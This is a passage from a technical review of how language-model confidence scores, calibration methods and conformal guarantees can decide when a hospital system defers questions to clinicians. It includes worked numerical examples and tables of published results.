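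DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. If every confidence is 0.10 too high, a cut-off of 0.85 works like one of 0.75, and the system wrongly keeps answers whose real accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.85. Keeping each of these answers costs up to 10 more than deferring it, or 5 more on average if their accuracies are evenly spread. A bias of 0.20 would affect twice as many answers and double the average loss on each, so the total loss would be four times as large. A hospital that knew the bias could remove the loss without recalibrating, by raising the cut-off by the same amount.

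In RiskEval, the test by Wang and colleagues that penalises wrong answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 85% on Humanity's Last Exam. Its ECE was 0.726, so it was probably right on only about 12% of the questions. Even after the researchers applied the mathematically correct cut-off to these confidences, its rescaled score over the higher penalties was −0.462, the worst of the ten models and below the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

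A hospital that expects some miscalibration but doesn't know its direction has a reason to set the cut-off higher. With these costs, a needless deferral wastes at most 15, when the answer was certain to be right, while wrongly keeping an answer can waste 85, when it was certain to be wrong. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) considers a similar question about treatment. Its example is a treatment threshold of 5%, which makes sense if treating someone who needs it does 19 times as much good as needless treatment does harm. The paper suggests that a lower threshold might be better if the predicted risks may be somewhat wrong.

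### Deferring a fixed share

If staff can review 30% of the questions, the system should defer the 30% with the lowest confidence. This takes only a good ranking, as Geifman and El-Yaniv noted. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that correcting the confidence scores leaves every achievable combination of coverage and error rate unchanged if the correction keeps the answers in the same order and creates no ties. Calibration is therefore unnecessary here. The ranking doesn't even need to be complete, since the order within the deferred 30% makes no difference.

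This assumes that the questions have similar stakes. Deferring one question saves (1 − p − e)L − k, which depends on the stakes as well as the model's confidence. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right about a drug dose, where an error costs 1,000, and a 50% chance of being right about an appointment, where an error costs 10. If the person is wrong 5% of the time and asking costs 5, deferring the dose question saves 45, while deferring the appointment question loses 0.5. A ranking by confidence alone would defer the appointment question first. To compare questions with different stakes, the hospital needs real probabilities even when the number of deferrals is fixed.

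### Keeping to an error limit

A limit such as "no more than 10% of the answers we use may be wrong" applies to the average error rate of the answers kept, while a cut-off applies to the least certain of them. The difference matters even when scores are perfectly calibrated, as in this invented set of 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 30 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 30 |
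| 0.70 | 200 | 60 |

A hospital might set the cut-off at 0.90 to match its 10% error limit. It would then keep 600 answers, 30 of them wrong (5%). With a cut-off of 0.85, it could keep 800 answers, 60 of them wrong (7.5%). The 0.90 cut-off therefore sends staff 200 questions that the limit didn't require them to see. A calibrated cut-off of 0.9 gives an accuracy of at least 90% among the answers kept, and usually higher, though Shen describes it as near 90%.

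The hospital can find the better cut-off by marking a sample of answers and counting the errors above each possible cut-off. This would work just as well if the three scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so calibration isn't necessary for an error limit either. Calibrated scores would be sufficient, because the average confidence of the answers kept would then equal their accuracy. But the hospital would have to mark a sample anyway to know that the scores are calibrated.

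### Accuracy near a cost-based cut-off

With a cost-based cut-off of 0.85, answers scored just above it should be right at least 85% of the time, and those just below it less than 85%. If both remain true as the bands of scores above and below the cut-off widen, no other cut-off on the same score would cost less, even if confidence doesn't match accuracy elsewhere.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee this, because ECE averages over all answers. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are perfectly calibrated, and the other 100 have a confidence of 0.90 but are right 75% of the time. ECE is only 0.015, yet the system keeps all 100 overconfident answers, at an extra cost of 10 each.

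A high ECE can also be harmless. Suppose a second model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 90% of them are right. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 0.60, and 30% of them are right. Its ECE is 0.195, 13 times the first model's, but a cut-off of 0.85 still results in the choice with the lower expected loss for every answer.

ECE does limit the average loss from wrong choices. The system chooses wrongly only when the cut-off lies between the stated confidence and the real accuracy. The extra loss is then L times the distance from the accuracy to the cut-off, which is at most L times the gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over all questions, the extra loss is at most L × ECE. For the first model this limit is 1.5 per question, and the actual figure is 1.0. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove a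 similar bound, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls ECE only a loose upper bound on the loss from bad decisions.

With the ECE of 0.046 that Kumaran and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, the average loss could be as high as 4.6 per question. That is large compared with the loss of only 15 from deferring every question.

The bound also applies to the true ECE, which Rossellini and colleagues show is very hard to estimate. The usual method groups answers with similar confidence, and opposite errors within a group can cancel. Suppose half the answers in a group have confidence 0.84 and are right 94% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.86 and are right 76% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero, but a cut-off of 0.85 defers the half that should be kept and keeps the half that should be deferred.

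Rossellini and colleagues propose a different measure, Cutoff Calibration Error. For any range of confidence, such as 0.85 to 1, they multiply the gap between average confidence and accuracy by the share of answers in that range. The measure is the largest result over all possible ranges. If it is small, a user could gain little by moving the cut-off. Unlike ECE, it can be estimated reliably from a sample. It would detect the errors in the last example, because a range can include the 0.84 scores and leave out the 0.86 ones. A small value doesn't rule out a gain from keeping answers with lower scores and deferring those with higher ones, but few people would consider doing that.

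A hospital with one cut-off in mind can mark only the answers whose confidence scores fall in a band around it. Even with 100 marked answers in that band and a true accuracy of 85%, the estimated accuracy could easily be off by seven points in either direction. If a tenth of all answers fall in the band, finding 100 of them takes about 1,000 questions.

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence c with one number, the temperature T:

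c′ = σ(logit(c)/T), where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), e here being the base of natural logarithms.

With T = 2, this means taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. The correction would therefore lower the confidence of the overconfident answers in the earlier example enough for the system to defer them. Developers choose T by testing values on questions with known answers. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions and chose T = 4.1. Applied to a single score, that temperature lowers 99.99% to about 90%.

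The correction doesn't change the ranking, because the larger of two odds is still larger after taking a root. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve therefore stay the same. Kumaran and colleagues say this of their method too, but they rescaled the probabilities of all four options together, which can change the order. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another has 0.52, 0.46, 0.01 and 0.01. With T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.39 for the first question and 0.45 for the second, so the second now ranks higher.

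Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Shen tested this limit with the stated confidence of 11 small open models from 2024 and 2025, using 200 questions to fit each correction. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression, described below, and Platt scaling. Platt scaling uses σ(a × logit(c) + b), where the extra term b can shift every score up or down.

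| Model and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.52 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.51 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 3 12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.64 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.66 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

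The two ARC results for Gemma show that calibration can settle whether to use a model at all, even when the model's score can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Before correction, Gemma 3 1B's average confidence was about 94%, so a cut-off of 0.85 would have kept most of its answers at a cost of about 75 each, when deferring cost 15. After Platt scaling, its confidence is close to its accuracy of 25.5%, so the rule correctly defers everything. Gemma 3 12B's corrected confidence is close to 89%, so the rule correctly keeps nearly everything.

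Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on ARC, and all three corrections made its calibration slightly worse. A correction fitted to 200 questions picks up some of their random variation.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy shouldn't fall as confidence rises. It sorts the marked answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy does fall. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and gets 60%, 75%, 70% and 90% of them right, respectively. The method merges the 80% and 90% groups and gives both a confidence of 72.5%. It changes the 70% group's confidence to 60% and the 95% group's to 90%.

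Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it creates ties. In Shen's tests it reduced about 20 different confidence levels to about five on average, and sometimes to one. Shen prefers Platt scaling for this reason. Rossellini and colleagues view isotonic regression more favourably, because they can bound its Cutoff Calibration Error for a given sample size, while Platt scaling can remain miscalibrated however much data it has.

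The disagreement matters less than it seems, because ties are a problem when a clinic wants to defer an exact share of questions, and for that it can use the original scores without recalibrating. With a cost-based cut-off, tied answers have the same estimated accuracy and should be treated the same way. Isotonic regression therefore seems the better choice for a cost-based cut-off, with Platt scaling a reasonable substitute when there are too few marked questions.

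No single correction suits every kind of question. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC's science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These temperatures would leave a stated confidence of 95% at about 95% on ARC but lower it to about 58% on TruthfulQA. A temperature fitted to a mixture of the two datasets could make confidence match accuracy on average but not on either dataset.

### When opposite errors cancel

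In practice, p is the share of right answers among similar cases, and it depends on which cases count as similar. The derivation instead treats p as a property of one question, although a given answer is either right or wrong. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) note in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a probability for a single answer may not be a coherent idea.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from Qwen3-8B's answers to computer security questions, using confidence scores they had already corrected for each topic. Among the answers scored between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks like good calibration. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers.

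| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered several answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

(The counts of 34 and 87 follow from the published percentages.)

With the earlier costs and a person who is wrong 30% of the time, the cut-off is 0.65 and the system keeps all 87 answers. The 34 in the first row then cost 50 each, when deferring them would have cost 35. With a person who is wrong 10% of the time, the cut-off is 0.85 and the system defers all 87. Deferring the 53 in the second row costs 15 each, when answering them would have cost about 9. Each cut-off therefore handles one of the two groups wrongly. The researchers chose this case as an illustration and the groups are small, but the difference in accuracy between them is far too large to be chance.

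The same thing can happen between tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed decisions to a person. The estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it was up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

In a hospital, the groups might be specialties, languages or kinds of patient. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, show how much language can matter. They used a simple text classifier, instead of a language model, to sort news in 16 African languages into seven topics and pass uncertain articles to a person. They set one cut-off using conformal prediction on data from all the languages, aiming for at most 10% of all articles to get a wrong automatic label, and compared it with a separate cut-off for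 each language.

| Somali news | One cut-off for all languages | Separate Somali cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets with the right topic | 77.5% | about 90% |
| Articles passed to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic labels that were right | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| All articles with a wrong automatic label (calculated) | 19% | 3% |

The average over all 16 languages met the 90% target for prediction sets, so checking only the average would have missed the problem. The separate cut-off solved it, but probably by deferring more articles than necessary, since only about 3% of Somali articles then got a wrong automatic label, well below the 10% limit.

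In a second test, on the sentiment of tweets, the worst case was Oromo, a language absent from the classifier's training data. With the shared cut-off, the classifier labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets without a person, and 33.8% of those labels were correct, about what guessing among three labels would give. With a cut-off fitted to Oromo, it passed 96.8% of the tweets to a person.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Correcting the scores within each group has much the same effect. Once the scores are correct in every group, groups with the same losses from errors and deferrals have the same optimal cut-off, and more questions are deferred from the groups the model handles badly.

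Without such a correction, deferral can make a system less fair. Vangala and Navya cite a 2021 paper by Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, *Selective classification can magnify disparities across groups*, which showed that withholding uncertain answers can widen the gaps between groups. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for one group of patients and 70% for another. If the model is more confident in its errors for the second group, a cut-off might remove most of the first group's errors but few of the second's, raising accuracy on the remaining answers to 95% and 72%. Overall accuracy improves, but the gap grows from 10 points to 23.

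### Calibrating many groups at once

Correcting each group's scores separately is simple when each question belongs to one group, but a question can belong to several, such as a cardiology question in Spanish about a child. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. The basic method finds the combination of group and confidence level where the gap between confidence and accuracy matters most, and moves those scores to the observed accuracy. It repeats this until all remaining gaps are small.

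Unlike temperature scaling of a single score, this can improve the ranking. In the computer security example, it would move 34 answers from about 76% towards 50% and 53 answers towards 91%, so a cut-off could separate the two groups.

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to four open models from 2022 and 2023. They grouped questions either by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. The table gives the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within two topics, using the groups based on yes-or-no answers.

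| Topic | No correction | One correction, by bins | One correction, smooth curve | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Law | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

A squared gap of 0.062 corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, and 0.006 to about 8. Nearly all the improvement came from a single smooth curve, similar to Platt scaling, that used no information about groups. The basic form of multicalibration did worse than that curve because it overfitted small groups. The improved form corrects over wider ranges of confidence and stops when the corrections no longer help on separate questions. It was the best method for both topics by a small margin.

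Fedorova and colleagues found a clearer benefit from grouping answers by how the model had reasoned. A language model read Qwen3-8B's reasoning and noted features such as expressed uncertainty or the revision of an earlier claim. On four general question sets, adding these groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the score fell from 0.127 to 0.112. Reasoning groups alone lowered it to 0.113, which suggests that how a model reached an answer can be a better guide to its reliability than the subject of the question.

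The method can only protect groups that someone has listed and that the software can recognise before it uses the answer. Each group also needs its own marked questions. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 per language were enough. With 20 per language, the share of prediction sets containing the right topic typically varied by six percentage points from one sample to another, compared with two points with 200. At 100 to 200 questions per specialty, a hospital with 20 specialties would need 2,000 to 4,000, and several times as many to get reliable scores for each language within each specialty.

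## How can the error rate among answered questions be guaranteed?

A hospital can limit the error rate among the answers it uses by marking a sample of the model's answers and using that sample to choose a cut-off that meets the limit with, say, 95% confidence. A strict limit requires hundreds of marked answers, and the guarantee holds only while the mix of questions and the model stay the same. Standard conformal prediction, which several of the medical studies use, gives a different guarantee that does not limit this error rate.

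### What a 90% prediction set promises

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard guarantee that, at α = 0.1, the set for a new question has at most a 10% probability of missing the right answer, averaged over the random draw of both the calibration questions and the new question. The guarantee doesn't cover which questions the misses fall on.

Suppose a hospital uses the model's answer whenever the prediction set has one member and defers the other questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 600 get a one-answer set, and 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right answer. The error rate among the answers the hospital uses could then be anywhere from 0%, if all the misses fall among the 400 deferred questions, to 16.7% (100/600), if they all fall among the 600. The 90% guarantee allows either outcome. The worst-case error rate rises as one-answer sets become rarer,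 reaching 33% if only 300 questions get one.

With two possible answers, such as true and false, the misses have fewer places to fall. A set with both answers always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove that the error rate among one-answer sets is then

(α − share of empty sets) / share of one-answer sets.

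The formula gives the same 16.7% if no sets are empty, and 13.3% if 2% are. Software can count both kinds of set without knowing any right answers, so a hospital could estimate this error rate without marking answers to new questions. The formula is exact only if the system receives each right answer before the next question arrives, and a fixed calibration set adds some uncertainty. With four or five options, larger sets can also leave out the right answer, so the formula gives a worst case, not the actual rate.

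Free-text answers raise the same issue. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one conformal method for generated text guarantees a set with at least one acceptable answer, but that this guarantee doesn't limit errors among answers that a system accepts individually.

### Limiting the selective error rate directly

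*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes CIC, a method that limits the error rate among answered questions. It works with any uncertainty score, calibrated or not.

1. Run the model on a calibration set, record an uncertainty score for each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. List the candidate cut-offs before looking at the results.
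3. For each cut-off, count the answers it would accept and the errors among them, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Use the loosest cut-off whose upper bound is within the limit. If there is none, report that the limit is unattainable.

The upper bound allows for the chance that the sample contains unusually few errors. Suppose a cut-off accepts 200 calibration answers and 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the Clopper–Pearson bound, calculated from exact binomial probabilities, shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 8.3%. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln 20 / (2 × 200)), or 8.7 percentage points, to the observed rate, giving 13.7%. If the limit were 10%, the cut-off would therefore pass only under the Clopper–Pearson bound.

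Dong and Shinnou tested seven small open models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday reasoning. They measured uncertainty by semantic entropy over ten samples. They split the questions at random 100 times, each time using half for calibration and half for testing. The table gives average results for five of the models with the exact bound.

| Model | Error rate, all questions | Answered, 5% limit | Error rate, 5% limit | Answered, 10% limit | Error rate, 10% limit |
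|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 4.3% | 76.6% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 24% | 17.6% | 4.0% | 62.3% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 13.2% | 7.1% |

The averages leave out splits in which no cut-off passed. At the 5% limit, that happened in 34 splits for Qwen2.5-3B and 86 for Vicuna-13B. Llama made more errors overall than Qwen2.5-3B but could answer more than twice as many questions at that limit, evidently because fewer of its errors were among its most confident answers.

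The guarantee covers only what the marking rule counts as an error. On TriviaQA, where the models answered in their own words, software marked an answer right if its text was similar enough to the reference answer. Qwen2.5-3B got only 16.3% wrong by that rule, which is surprisingly good for such a small model and may mean the marking was lenient. A similarity rule could easily accept "KRAS G12D" when the right answer is "KRAS G12C". *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) adds that developers must choose the marking rule before calibration and not change it afterwards.

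### Learn-then-Test and conformal risk control

CIC is close to an older method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each cut-off, Learn-then-Test assumes that the error rate is above the limit, then calculates the probability of finding so few errors in the sample if the rate were exactly at the limit. The cut-off passes if that probability is below 5%. CIC's exact bound falls within the limit in the same cases, so the two tests are equivalent. *COIN* (2025) had also applied upper bounds of this kind to language models. The certified rule that Wang and colleagues used for unanimous medical answers applies Learn-then-Test.

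Conformal risk control extends prediction sets to other kinds of loss, but it requires that the loss never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. The selective error rate can rise when the cut-off is raised. In the ten invented answers used earlier to define selective accuracy, a cut-off of 0.80 keeps five answers, one of them wrong (20%). Raising it to 0.92 keeps three, one of them still wrong (33%). The method's inventors prove that its guarantee can fail badly for losses that can rise in this way.

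A deferral rule can instead limit the share of all questions that get a wrong automatic answer, because deferring more questions never raises that share. With n calibration questions, the rule uses the loosest cut-off for which (errors + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 2% limit, up to 19 of them can get wrong automatic answers. But if the system answers only 40% of questions, wrong answers to 2% of all questions make up 5% of the answers it gives.

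| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | Share of sets that miss the right answer | On average over calibration sets |
| Conformal risk control | A loss that never rises with caution, such as wrong automatic answers per question | On average over calibration sets |
| Learn-then-Test and CIC | Error rate among answered questions | With a chosen confidence, such as 95% |

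A guarantee that holds on average still allows many hospitals to exceed the error limit, as long as others fall far enough below it. With a 95% confidence guarantee, at most one calibration set in 20 should produce a cut-off that lets the error rate exceed the limit.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to the selective error rate by adding an allowance for how far the chosen cut-off moves when one calibration question is left out. With 1,000 questions, a 5% limit and a cut-off that moves by five places in the ranking, the allowance is about one percentage point. However, the published bound appears to omit a step. The derivation limits excess errors as a share of all questions rather than of answered questions, so a system that answers only half of them would need an allowance of about two points.

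### How many marked answers a limit needs

Suppose a hospital fixes one cut-off in advance and finds no errors among k accepted calibration answers. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99^k, which first falls below 5% at k = 299. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 accepted answers, all of them correct. The table shows how many it takes if some are wrong.

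| Limit | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

These numbers count only accepted answers. If the cut-off accepts 60% of questions, the hospital needs about 500 marked questions to get 299 accepted answers.

A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would probably still fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need a test of about 1,900 accepted answers that allows up to 12 errors.

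Testing many cut-offs takes even more data. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an unsafe cut-off, so with 100 tests the chance of passing at least one can be much higher. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 cut-offs, each test is allowed only a 0.05% chance of passing an unsafe one, and showing that the error rate is at most 1% then takes 757 accepted answers without an error.

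Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, ran simulations in which they chose the loosest cut-off with an observed error rate of at most 5% on 200 calibration cases. They made no allowance for chance variation in the sample, and the true error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials. A hospital that chose its cut-off this way, by only counting the errors above each possible one, would take the same risk.

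With the exact bound and a Bonferroni correction, no trial exceeded the limit, but the system answered fewer than 1% of cases. The correction covered 200 cut-offs. Even at the 90% confidence that Zhou and Wang used, a cut-off then needs at least 149 accepted cases to meet a 5% limit, even if the system gets all of them right. Few cut-offs could meet that requirement with only 200 cases in total.

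Learn-then-Test can avoid most of this drawback. The hospital tests the cut-offs in an order fixed in advance, usually from strict to loose, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because an unsafe cut-off can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes. The first cut-off shouldn't be too strict. One that accepts a single answer can't pass even if that answer is right, so testing would stop immediately. The Learn-then-Test paper's own example drops cut-offs that accept fewer than 25 cases.

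CIC's proof uses the Bonferroni correction, but its experiments don't. Dong and Shinnou say they tested cut-offs in a fixed order instead, yet their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a cut-off and continues after failures. The proof therefore doesn't cover the results in the table. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee is cleanest for cut-offs chosen in advance.

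For most of the models this seems to have done little harm, since errors stayed below the limit on average. An exception is Vicuna-13B at the 5% limit, where the error rate averaged 5.5% across the 14 splits in which a cut-off passed. When most calibration samples yield no passing cut-off, the few that do are likely to have passed by luck. Even a valid method would allow this, because its guarantee counts every failure to find a cut-off as a safe outcome. A hospital therefore should not trust a cut-off it found by drawing new calibration samples until one passed.

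### When the questions or the model change

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that future questions behave like further random draws from the pool that supplied the calibration questions. A different mix of patients at a new hospital can be enough to break this assumption. Suppose 80% of the accepted answers in the calibration set concern routine cases, with a 2% error rate, and 20% concern rare diseases, with a 15% error rate. The overall rate is 4.6%, within a 5% limit. At a specialist hospital where the two are equally common, the rate would be 8.5%, although the model is no worse at either kind of question.

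Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied an early version of this problem. Their BERT-based model answered questions by picking out words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and another dataset, such as questions about news stories. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single confidence cut-off therefore let through too many errors on the unfamiliar half.

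They then trained a small classifier to predict whether the model was right, using SQuAD and a third dataset that was not in the test. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of questions with the classifier and 48% with the model's own probabilities. A perfect ranking of the answers would have allowed 75%. These figures use the cut-off that gave 80% accuracy on the test questions, so they show that the classifier ranks answers better but don't guarantee the same accuracy on new questions.

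In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single limit for all questions failed in 31% to 39% of trials when the mix shifted towards harder ones. Separate limits for each group kept errors at or near the target. In another comparison in the same paper, however, dividing questions by subject and difficulty cut the share answered from 85% to 48%.

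Separate limits don't help with a group that is missing from the calibration set. Zhou and Wang simulated this too, using methods that should have exceeded the limit in at most 10% of trials. They exceeded it in at most 1% of trials with familiar groups, but in 9% to 30% with new ones. In a test on detecting AI-generated images, the outcome depended almost entirely on which generators were new. With a 20% limit, the exact bound never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three.

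As a precaution, Zhou and Wang tried the strictest cut-off that any calibration group required. In the simulations, this reduced failures to between 0% and 7% of trials. But at a 10% limit, the share of cases answered under the exact bound fell from 62% to 2%.

A new hospital usually has plenty of questions without marked answers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use such questions to adjust the calibration, giving more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. This assumes that the mix of questions has changed but that the model is as accurate as before on any given kind of question. They also require the system to answer a minimum share of questions, since it could meet almost any error limit by deferring nearly everything.

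Their method certified a cut-off in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates was wrong. When they moved from SQuAD to news questions, one of the changes that Kamath and colleagues had studied, the method certified no cut-off. A later estimate suggested that no cut-off could have met both requirements.

Updating the model can also invalidate a certificate, because a new version may give different answers and scores. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hypothetical hospital that retrains its clinical assistant on its own cases every week. Testing last week's version doesn't guarantee this week's error rate. With multiple-choice questions, the hospital could run each new version on the same calibration set and have software mark the answers. People would have to mark free-text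 answers again for each version. The calibration set would be no use for either type of question if the hospital had also trained the model on it.

### What monitoring can detect

After deployment, software can track the uncertainty scores, the share of questions deferred, and the topics and languages of the questions. A sudden rise in deferrals or in questions about children would suggest that the calibration set no longer matches the incoming questions. But these records can't show whether answers with the same uncertainty score have become less accurate, as in Kamath and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell from 80% to 45%. A similar drop probably made Moon's TriviaQA threshold fail on PopQA.

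Staff can notice the model's errors on deferred questions, but the error limit applies to accepted answers, which they rarely check. To monitor those, the hospital has to check a random sample. At 50 answers a week, collecting the 299 error-free answers that support a 1% limit would take six weeks. If the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, a week's sample would still contain no errors 22% of the time.

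Repeating an ordinary test every week gives an unsafe rule more chances to pass, just as trying many cut-offs does. Khosravi and Huo avoid this with a running score that works like a series of bets. With a 5% limit on the error rate and a moderate bet, the score starts at 1, and software multiplies it by 1.025 after each right answer and by 0.525 after each wrong one. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the score after every answer and certify the cut-off once it reaches 20.

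A score that starts at 1 takes 122 right answers in a row to reach 20, compared with 59 for a single test at a time fixed in advance. The researchers keep a separate score for each of 15 cut-offs and require more than 20 to correct for trying several cut-offs. Their guarantee also allows the error rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It assumes that conditions change only slowly between restarts of the score.

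The main obstacle in medicine is finding out which answers are wrong. Khosravi and Huo assume that software can check every output, for example by testing whether a dose is allowed or a guideline citation is valid. Their limit on the error rate applies only to errors the check detects, so a wrong diagnosis with a permitted dose would count as correct.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the abstention rule using partial feedback as the system runs. When the questions changed from general knowledge to MedQA, the error rate stayed close to the target, though the system became less efficient. To get this feedback, a clinic without a reliable automatic check would have to pay staff to mark answers the system had already accepted.

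## Do people do better on the questions that are handed to them?

In some tests, people do better than the model on the questions it defers, but questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and simulations. No published study appears to have followed a language model's uncertain answers through to a clinician's reply and then measured the accuracy of the combined system.

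### When deferral lowers accuracy

Suppose a model answers 600 questions about common conditions and 400 about rare ones, and a general practitioner receives whatever the model defers.

| Questions | Number | Model right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 600 | 90% | 95% |
| Rare conditions | 400 | 60% | 50% |

The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, at 0.90 for the common conditions and 0.60 for the rare ones. If the hospital defers the 400 uncertain questions about rare conditions, selective accuracy rises from 78% to 90%, but combined accuracy is 74% because the clinician gets 200 of the 400 right. The model alone would have scored 78% and the clinician alone 77%. Deferring the common questions and keeping the rare ones would have given 81%.

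The cost-based cut-off prevents this only if the hospital knows how often the clinician errs on each kind of question. This clinician is wrong on 23% of all 1,000 questions. If asking costs nothing and the hospital uses that average, the cut-off is 0.77. The rule still defers the rare questions and keeps the common ones, which is the wrong choice for both.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma. The model may be very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind and pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

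### Learning when the person will be right

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which training takes account of the person's errors as well as the model's. In the older approach, rejection learning, the model pays a fixed penalty for every question it passes on. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss from the person's own answer. For one question, the loss is

(1 − s) × loss from the model's answer + s × loss from the person's answer,

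where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every question, as it would be for somebody who never errs. In their experiments, which used simulated decision-makers, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate and less biased.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. To train a model to do this, they add one extra output, "defer", to the outputs for the possible answers, and turn them all into probabilities with the softmax function. The loss on a training question is

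−log p(right answer) − m × log p(defer),

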